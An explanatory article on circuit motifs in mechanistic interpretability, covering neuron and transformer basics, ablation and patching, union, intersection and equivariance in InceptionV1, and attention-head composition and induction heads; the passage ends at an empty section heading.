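# Circuit motifs in neural networks and whether they are clean, separable units

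## Circuits, motifs and three tests of a clean unit

A circuit motif is a pattern of computation that recurs in the circuits of one neural network or of different networks. Examples include copying an earlier word and responding only when two conditions both hold. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research in which researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its output by examining its internal parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work is needed because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

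Motifs appeal to these researchers because someone who has understood a pattern once could recognise it elsewhere and skip most of the analysis. This depends on motifs being fairly clean units, which means that their parts do one job, that a researcher can remove a motif without breaking something else, and that the same motif turns up in other networks. Researchers disagree about how well real motifs fit that description.

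### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Its basic element, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns every negative number into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron's output is

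a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This output is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −4 and no bias has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 2 and 1. When its inputs are 2 and 2, the sum is −2, so the activation is zero. One neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every input.

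The first work on circuit motifs concerned networks that classify images, above all one called InceptionV1. Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At every token position the network keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its own output to it. If one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer ℓ is

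h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Because the result is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual parts.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, along with a key and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The head scores each key by how well it matches the query and converts the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. These proportions determine how much the head takes from each position, and the value vectors contain the information it copies. The head mixes the values in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds it to the residual stream.

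An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons and processes each token position separately. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads route information between positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. At the end, the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's most likely next token.

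### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Sometimes a single neuron carries it. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. To support this interpretation, they generated images that strongly activated the neurons, inspected the photographs that activated them most, and drew artificial curves at different angles. In other cases, a feature is represented by a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and no single neuron shows it clearly. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the network's behaviour in the matching way, since an activation may track a property that the network never uses.

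A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights let window detectors excite it from the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors from the lower part. The window, wheel and car detectors and the weights between them form a small circuit. In a transformer, the parts may also be whole attention heads or MLP layers, and the connections are then the routes by which one part's output reaches another.

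Definitions of "circuit" differ in some details. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the word only for the minimal subgraph responsible for a task, whereas the definition in *Zoom In* has no such requirement. Some researchers look for a circuit that accounts for a whole task across many prompts, while others look for one that accounts for a single output on a single prompt.

### Ablation and activation patching

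Reading weights can suggest what a circuit does, and researchers test this by changing something inside the network and checking how the output changes. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that one attention head supplies the location. In an ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with zero, or with its average over many unrelated texts, and runs the model again. If the logit for "Paris" drops from 14 to 9, the head was contributing. If the logit hardly moves, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change.

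Activation patching uses a second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher records the head's output on that prompt and inserts it into the run on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", the head carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Ablation alone could not show this, because removing a head that only kept the sentence grammatical might also lower the logit for "Paris".

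One formula covers both operations. For a set of parts S and an input x, Barez and colleagues define the causal effect as

s(S, x) = M(original run) − M(run with the outputs of S replaced),

where M is a score that the researcher selects, for instance the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The measured effect therefore depends on the score and on the replacement value as well as on the network. Researchers can also turn the procedure round and replace everything outside a proposed circuit. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit, run in this way without the rest, still reproduces the network's behaviour.

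### When neurons are the wrong units

A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 1,000 neurons can fit only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more if they overlap slightly. Many researchers regard superposition as a main cause of polysemantic neurons.

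Researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features. It approximates a vector of activations h as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and the entries of z are their weights, nearly all of which are zero.

A transcoder is a related auxiliary network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again using a few active features. Researchers can use it to trace how features before the layer produce features after it. They often present the result as an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on one another and on the model's output.

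### Two meanings of "motif"

The word "motif" came into network science from the study of biological sequences, where it means a short stretch that recurs in DNA or proteins. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, extended it to wiring diagrams to break the bacterium's gene regulation network into basic building blocks. Later that year Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, defined a network motif as a pattern of interconnections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it, and systems biologists still use this definition. For example, three genes in which the first regulates the second and both regulate the third form a motif if the real network contains many more copies of this arrangement than chance would produce. Because the definition is comparative,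 a pattern that is a motif in one network may be ordinary in another, as IEEE's *Network motifs* explains. Milo and colleagues found that food webs and gene networks have different motifs.

The 2002 definition requires a motif to pass a statistical test but not to have a known function, so biologists had to establish function separately. In the Weizmann Institute's *Network motifs*, the laboratory of Uri Alon, who co-wrote both 2002 papers, reports experiments on each motif in the *E. coli* network and concludes that each can serve as an elementary circuit with a defined function, such as a filter or a pulse generator. In *All in the network family*, a news article about his group's research, Alon said he hoped to take networks apart into elementary circuits, as an engineer would to understand a device.

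This second step attracted interpretability researchers. Gabriel Goh, a member of the InceptionV1 team, had found a recurring pattern in the network's weights before the team had a name for it. Nick Cammarata, who had learned of circuit motifs from two colleagues, then drew the connection to systems biology. *Zoom In* defines a circuit motif as a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits. Its examples include equivariance (neurons that detect the same shape at different angles have correspondingly rotated weights) and taking the union of several cases. Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea because understanding one motif helps with every network that contains it. They suggested that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

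A pattern counts as a motif in the 2020 sense if researchers keep finding it and can say what it computes. This usage drops the original statistical test, which requires comparison with a randomised network. *Unboxing the Black Box* also applies the word to recurring patterns without requiring a count.

The statistical and functional senses of "motif" can differ even for a single neuron. Suppose two inputs, each either 0 or 1, feed a ReLU neuron through weights of 1. With a bias of −1, the neuron is active only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Changing the bias to 0 makes it active if either input is 1, so it computes OR. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, so a count of wiring patterns would group together two functions that an interpretability researcher wants to distinguish. In interpretability, "motif" alone normally has the functional sense, and "wiring motif" is a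 convenient name for the statistical one.

### The three tests

Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for a clean motif, and Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge for the whole field. But if motifs are to make networks simpler to explain, they must meet three requirements. A motif is single-purpose if its parts do only one job. It is separable if removing it stops its function and leaves other functions intact. It is reproducible if researchers find the same motif in other trained networks and with other methods of analysis.

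A unit can be single-purpose without being separable. Suppose two neurons in a small language model raise the logit of a closing bracket whenever a bracket is open, and respond to nothing else. They are single-purpose. But if a researcher ablates them and a second, previously inactive pair of neurons takes over, the model still closes its brackets, and the motif fails the test of separability. A single-purpose part can also fail this test if many circuits depend on its output, because removing it damages all of them.

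Conversely, a motif can be separable even though its parts do two jobs. For example, the two neurons might also raise the logits of month names after a number, as in "14 July". If other neurons raise those logits enough that the model still names the month without the pair, ablating the pair removes only the model's closing brackets.

Reproducibility is independent of the other two tests. The bracket neurons might be single-purpose and separable in one network, while a second network, trained on the same text but starting from different random weights, spreads the job over forty neurons that also do other things. Or every network might contain the same pair of bracket neurons, but the pair might also handle months in each one. The motif would then be reproducible but not single-purpose in any of them.

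The third test also needs to specify what should recur. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuit-finding methods can recover structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Such circuits would pass the test if only the computation has to recur, but fail if the parts and connections do too. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge.

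Each test is a matter of degree, and Barez and colleagues propose graded scores that come close to measuring the second and third. Their necessity score is the share of performance on a behaviour that ablation removes. Their specificity score divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the bracket neurons lowers the bracket score by 2.0 and three control scores by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, specificity is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. A fourth control could lower that figure but not raise it, so a high score may reflect a short list of controls. The same researchers measure stability across training runs or repeated analyses by averaging the similarity of the results over all pairs of runs. The single-purpose test has no equally direct score, because a researcher who has found one job for a neuron may always have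 missed another.

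## Elementary motifs in weights: union, intersection, inhibition and equivariance

The first circuit motifs came from the weights of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. InceptionV1 is convolutional, meaning it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. A small grid of weights therefore connects two neurons in neighbouring layers, with one weight for each relative position. If the upper-left weight from neuron A to neuron B is positive, A excites B when A's feature appears above and to the left of B's position.

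In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides the work into two steps. Researchers first establish what each neuron detects and name it accordingly, as a programmer would name a variable. They then read the weights between the named neurons. At the time, his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons well, with around 80% coverage in the layers closest to the image. The team's published grids of weights are slightly idealised. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate layer, and the team multiplied the weights into and out of that layer to get a single grid, which ignores one ReLU.

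### The original list

*Zoom In* names three motifs that recur in InceptionV1 and other models: equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. It illustrates equivariance with curve detectors, union with dog heads and superposition with cars.

Superposition is an odd member of the founding list because it entangles features, so that a single neuron serves more than one purpose. In mixed4c, a layer in the later middle of the network, one neuron detects cars. The next layer has no equally pure car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that a later layer can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

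The list also omits patterns that the same essay mentions. One is the use of negative weights to make neurons more specialised, which Gabriel Goh had found. According to the essay's introduction, some circuits also implement AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) over visual features. Later writers turned these remarks into separate entries called inhibition and intersection.

### Curve detectors

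Layer mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. Their input comes mainly from line detectors and simpler, "early" curve detectors in the previous layer. The 5 × 5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one for the same angle has large positive values along an arc and small negative or zero values around it. The full detector is therefore active when the early one detects pieces of curve along that arc. The weights from an early detector for the opposite orientation are negative along the arc.

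These negative weights make the detector more selective. Suppose a full detector gives a weight of 1 to early detectors that match its orientation and −1 to those with the opposite orientation. A clean arc that produces a matching response of 1 and no opposing response gives a total of 1. A rippled texture with curves facing both ways might produce a response of 1 in both, for a total of 0. Without inhibition, both inputs would give a total of 1, and the detector could not distinguish them.

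Responses to real photographs fit this account. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) sorted images by the sum that one of the ten neurons computed before its ReLU. Curves at the preferred angle gave the highest sums, and curves more than 45 degrees away from it gave the most negative. Straight lines and images without arcs mostly gave sums near zero.

### Equivariance

Equivariance is a relation among the ten detectors. Rotating the weights of one detector gives approximately the weights of another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the standard mathematical definition, in which a function f is equivariant if

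f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in a given set. For the curve detectors, x is an image and f(x) is the list of their ten activations at one position. On the left-hand side, g rotates the image. On the right-hand side, it moves each activation to the detector for the rotated angle. With ten evenly spaced detectors, one step is 36 degrees. If an image gives the activations (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), rotating it by one step should give (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

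An invariant function satisfies f(g·x) = f(x) instead, so its output stays the same when the image rotates. The sum of the ten activations above is invariant, because it is 7 before and after the rotation.

Symmetric weights can produce equivariance. Let T(a) be the rotated counterpart of neuron a. The weights are symmetric if

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

for every pair of neurons a and b in successive layers. Suppose the earlier layer is already equivariant, so that T(a) responds to the rotated image exactly as a responded to the original. Each input to T(b) then has the same value and the same weight as the corresponding input to b. If the biases are also equal, T(b) responds to the rotated image as b responded to the original, and the later layer is equivariant too. Engineers can build this symmetry into a network. InceptionV1 has it by design only for shifts of the image, and it learned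 the rotated copies during training.

A rotated family of neurons can appear even if the earlier layer contains no rotated copies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. All of them draw on the same two groups of neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns. Wherever one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and this arrangement rotates from one detector to the next. The researchers first saw the two groups in the weights, then checked them by factorising the weight matrix and testing the resulting factors on artificial textures. The groups' responses depended on how fine the texture was and hardly at all on its angle. Some connections fit less neatly. For example, one contributing neuron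 has its own spatial pattern but seems to act simply as another detector of fine detail.

Exchanging the inputs and outputs of the same weight pattern makes the output independent of orientation. In InceptionV1, neurons that detect a boundary between green and purple at various angles feed a neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple, or purple surrounded by green, regardless of the boundary's angle. In the curve circuit, both layers contain rotated copies of a detector, so each weight depends on the angle between the two detectors it connects.

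Equivariance in this sense also covers transformations other than rotation. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues describe detectors for the same colour contrast in different hues, circle detectors at different scales, and mirror-image pairs such as detectors for a human to the left or right of an animal. They also include detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts, although changing snout length is not a simple image operation.

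### How exact the symmetry is

The equation holds only approximately in InceptionV1. Each curve detector's response follows a bell curve around its preferred angle. *Curve Detectors* reports that the ten preferred angles are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. When a curve rotates into a gap, the whole family's response weakens instead of moving intact to the next neuron. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature can also shift an activation by several standard deviations, which would not happen in an ideal rotated family.

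Some of the irregularity comes from treating neurons as the units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve features at several of the missing angles. She also examined a "double curve" neuron that responds to two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve features and one remaining double-curve feature. In further autoencoders trained with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two ordinary ones were stronger, which suggests that the double-curve feature was at least partly a failure of the method. Gorton calls her paper a very early report, and it gives examples without a systematic count, so it does not establish how complete the family of curve features is.

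The published diagrams also make the weights look tidier than they are on average. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues say they chose four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and that other hue detectors have more complex connections than those shown. They warn that a unit may be wired slightly differently from the rest of its family, and that an explanation based on the family would miss the difference.

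Even so, the approximation saves a lot of work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the learned algorithm. The resulting neurons approximate the natural curve detectors across a range of angles and radii. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this network has around 50,000 parameters and that equivariance cut the amount to be understood about fiftyfold. He also notes that the artificial version lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures. The hand-built network is good evidence that the researchers had found the main algorithm for detecting curves, but it does not account for everything the natural neurons do.

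Other researchers measure equivariance without tracing circuits. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measure how fast f(g·x) and g·f(x) diverge as the transformation g grows from zero. This rate is zero for an exactly equivariant function. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) compares features at different depths of a network and finds that convolutional architecture, smaller model capacity and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) all increase learned equivariance. The amount of symmetry in a network therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the images.

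### Dog heads and union

ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to them. One four-layer circuit handles dog heads that face left and right. For three layers it has two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other at every step. Both pathways excite neurons at the end of the circuit, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

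The learned circuit's response depends on the position of the parts, although a simpler detector could respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Its units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the last step, the areas of excitation extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at the same point.

The inhibition between the pathways also changes the logical operation that the circuit performs. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let k be the strength of the inhibition. A simplified version of the circuit is

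L = max(0, l − k·r), R = max(0, r − k·l), U = L + R,

where L and R are the activations of the two pathways and U is the activation of the final neuron. If only one kind of evidence is present at strength 1, U is 1 for any positive k. If both are present at strength 1, U is 2(1 − k) for k up to 1. With no inhibition, U is 2, so the neuron adds up the cases. With k = 0.5, U is 1 and the circuit computes OR exactly. With k = 1, U is 0 and the circuit computes XOR. Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has "some XOR like properties", which puts it somewhere between a plain union and an exclusive one. Photographs rarely show one head facing both ways, so the difference has little effect on ordinary images.

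Olah reports an experiment that supports this reading of the right-hand pathway. When his team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The eyes, fur and snout also influence later head detectors by more direct routes, but those routes did not make up for the loss.

### Cars and intersection

In the intersection motif, a neuron is active only if several features are present together. The car detector in mixed4c, which has window inputs above and wheel inputs below, is a natural example. The arrangement of its weights explains why a wheel above a window would not count as a car, but whether wheels in the right place would be enough without windows depends on the bias and on how strongly the wheel detectors respond.

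A neuron with two inputs shows the difference. Its output is

m = ReLU(w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ − b),

where f₁ and f₂ are the activations of two features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is now a threshold that the neuron subtracts (the negative of the bias as defined earlier). Let both weights be 1, and let each feature be either 0 (absent) or 1 (present).

| f₁ | f₂ | Output with b = 0.5 | Output with b = 1.5 |
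|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron acts as OR, although it responds more strongly to two features than to one. With the higher threshold, it acts as AND. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Part 6* (2025), part of an online tutorial series, a neuron with any two positive weights computes OR if b is below the smaller weight, and AND if b is at least the larger weight but below the sum of the two. The OR condition also requires b to be at least 0, because a neuron with a negative threshold is active when both features are absent.

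Both conditions assume that the features are roughly binary. If f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0, the "AND" neuron receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and fires on one feature alone. Its output is the same as when both features are present at strength 1, so later layers cannot use it to distinguish the two cases. Raising the threshold to 2 would prevent this, but the neuron would then not fire when both features are present at strength 1.

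The range of activations determines whether any threshold can work. Suppose a feature that is present can have any activation from a minimum m₀ to a maximum M, and both weights are still 1. To compute AND, the neuron must stay silent when only one feature is present, even at its maximum, so b must be at least M. It must also fire when both features are at their minimum, so b must be below 2m₀. Both conditions can hold only if M is less than 2m₀. With five features that must all be present, M must be less than 1.25m₀. For OR, any threshold that is at least 0 and below m₀ works, however large M is. "Union" therefore tends to remain an accurate label when activations are graded, but "intersection" often doesn't.

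The activations of real features vary widely. The curve neuron that *Curve Detectors* examines most closely fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly, and its activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. Simple drawings of curves can push such neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average. A later neuron that receives such inputs may compute something close to AND on typical photographs and something else on an unusually clear image. A researcher who calls a neuron an intersection detector therefore needs to state the range of activations over which the label holds.

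### What the lists classify

In his 2020 slides, Olah still considered it an open question to what extent neural networks contain circuit motifs. He pointed out that the traditional study of motifs relies on very sparse graphs and asked whether something similar could work for neural networks. In a dense network, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so researchers learn little from the wiring diagram and have to define motifs by weights and functions. They can therefore classify circuits in several ways at once.

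*Mechanistic Interpretability Part 6* lists six motifs: copying, inhibition, equivariance, union, intersection and composition. It leaves out superposition, which was in the original list, and cautions that the motifs are not always clean or isolated. The names in this list and the original list describe different kinds of thing.

| Motif | What the name describes | What a researcher has to check |
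|---|---|---|
| Union | A logical operation | Whether each feature alone activates the neuron |
| Intersection | A logical operation | Whether even a strong single feature leaves the neuron silent |
| Inhibition | The sign of an influence | Whether more of one feature reduces another |
| Equivariance | A symmetry among several detectors | Whether transforming the input moves activity to the matching detector |
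| Copying | A relation between input and output | Whether a feature arrives essentially unchanged |
| Composition | A manner of assembly | Whether a later part uses an earlier part's output |
| Superposition | A manner of storage | Whether several features share the same neurons |

Several of these descriptions can apply to the same circuit because they cover different aspects of it. The dog-head circuit is a union of two cases. Its pathways inhibit each other, its weights are mirror images, and its later layers build on the results of earlier ones. *Zoom In* uses it to illustrate union, while the equivariance article by Olah and colleagues uses part of it to show how mirrored detectors combine into an invariant one. Finding four motifs in this circuit therefore doesn't mean that it has been divided into four parts.

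Circuits that turn equivariant features into invariant ones can also differ in their logic. In the dog-head circuit, a head facing either way is enough to activate the final neuron, so the circuit resembles a union (OR). InceptionV1 also combines curve detectors at different angles into circle detectors, which respond equally at every angle. A circle requires curves all the way round, so this circuit is closer to an intersection (AND).

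These motifs also differ in scale. A single negative weight can implement inhibition, but equivariance requires at least two detectors to compare. Shah argues in the Alignment Newsletter that equivariance is a property of the features and that the weights only reflect it. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues call it a motif but also a larger "structural phenomenon", since a given type of equivariance is often widespread in some layers and rare in others.

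These differences affect how the three tests of a clean motif apply. A researcher can ablate a union neuron and see whether the network still recognises both cases. Equivariance has no corresponding part to remove, because deleting one of ten curve detectors only leaves a gap in the family. Testing the symmetry would mean changing one detector's weights so that they no longer match the others. Reproducibility also means something different for each motif, since two networks could both have rotated families of curve detectors but combine them through different logical operations.

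## Motifs built from attention heads

The connections an attention head makes depend on the text, whereas the weight between two neurons in InceptionV1 is the same for every image. To describe a motif made of heads, researchers must therefore say where each head reads and what it writes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to obtain both descriptions from the weights of transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

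### The QK and OV circuits

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V turn residual stream vectors into queries, keys and values, and W_O turns the mixed values back into a residual stream vector. If xᵢ is the residual stream vector at position i, the attention score of position j is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by √d, but Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of algorithms written directly into transformer weights, include it. The attention proportions and the head's output are then

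αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

Both sums run over position i and all earlier positions. The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products, W_QK, which determines where the head reads, and W_OV, which determines what it writes.

In the first layer of these small models, xⱼ is essentially the token's embedding (its starting vector), so we can extend the two products to the whole vocabulary. Let W_E be the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. Each entry of the QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, is the attention score between a pair of tokens. Each entry of the OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is how much reading one token changes the logit of a possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers can look up any entry but need summaries to understand the whole.

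The split also predicts errors. Suppose a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

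### Testing a head for copying

A head copies if reading a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues test for copying with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit M. An eigenvector v is a combination of tokens that M only rescales:

M v = λ v,

where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, reading this combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. One such combination might cover plural words, for instance. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large surplus of positive ones suggests copying. A simple measure of the surplus is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all of them are positive. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

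The test can be misleading about individual tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV circuit with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the highest possible score. But the first entry on its diagonal is −1, so reading the first token lowers that token's logit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here 3), so positive eigenvalues show only that the matrix copies on average. Elhage and colleagues regard the test as strong evidence but not proof. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that carry gender, number or tense over from nearby words, which is copying in a looser sense.

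### Three kinds of composition

Later heads can build on the output of earlier heads because they read it from the residual stream. The three kinds of composition differ in where the earlier output enters the later head.

In Q-composition, an earlier head's output enters a later head's query, so the tokens that a position attends to can depend on information from elsewhere in the text. In K-composition, the output enters the keys, so the later head can select a token by its surroundings instead of its identity. Both Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern. In V-composition, the output enters the values, and the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved.

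Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single "virtual" head. If their attention patterns are A₁ and A₂, the virtual head has the pattern A₂A₁, and its output matrix is the product of their output matrices. For example, two previous-token heads together move information forward by two positions. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers could form virtual heads.

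Elhage and colleagues measured composition by multiplying the relevant matrices of two heads and comparing the size of the product with that expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, they mainly found K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. This finding held after they later corrected a programming error in the measurement, but they also found that two of the second-layer heads used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a separate ablation, removing the contribution of all virtual heads had little effect on the model's predictions, so V-composition mattered little in this model.

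### The induction motif

The second-layer heads implemented induction, which completes a repeated pattern. When a text contains A B … A, the motif raises the probability that B comes next. For example, in the text "Ada Lovelace wrote a program. Later Ada", if each word is one token, A is "Ada" and B is "Lovelace".

1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends to "Ada" and writes "preceded by Ada" into the residual stream. This mark occupies different dimensions from the embedding of "Lovelace" itself.
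2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer computes its query from the current token.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the marks, so the query for "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace".
4. The head attends to "Lovelace", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token.

Let tᵢ be a vector with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros for all other tokens. Apart from the scaling factor, the induction head's attention score then contains the term

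tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E) tⱼ₋₁,

where W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. The term compares the current token with the token before position j. If it matches identical tokens, the matrix in brackets should have mostly positive eigenvalues, just like a copying matrix. Elhage and colleagues found that every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this matrix and its OV circuit. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of which words usually follow one another could not help.

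The real previous-token head was less exact than the template. It attended mainly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the one two positions back. *The Transformer Cookbook*'s construction for reading exactly the previous position relies on hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of another induction mechanism in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one. If A occurs at positions 7 and 30, the query at position 30 matches position 8, where B is. This only works in models that add positional information to the residual stream, and many transformers don't add it there.

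### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues investigated how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, and measured it by comparing the loss (prediction error) at the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4. The two changes coincided in models of all sizes, but a third change could have caused both. For example, models might have acquired a general ability to compose layers during that period. The evidence is also coarser for large models, which were examined at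 only about 15 points in training.

To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with that of the token before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(a) kⱼ + (1 − σ(a)) kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(a) is a learned number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the work of the previous-token head within a single layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should then acquire it, and they did, although ordinary one-layer models acquired very little. Two-layer and larger models acquired it earlier than before.

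Ablation gave the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all in-context learning. Small models with MLP layers also lost much of it, but those results are harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers may interact. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models.

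| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The 2022 study therefore established that induction heads play a causal role in in-context learning in small models, but left open how much of it they account for in large ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reported that relatively little was still known about how induction heads differ from one another and how they emerge.

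### Induction through an MLP layer

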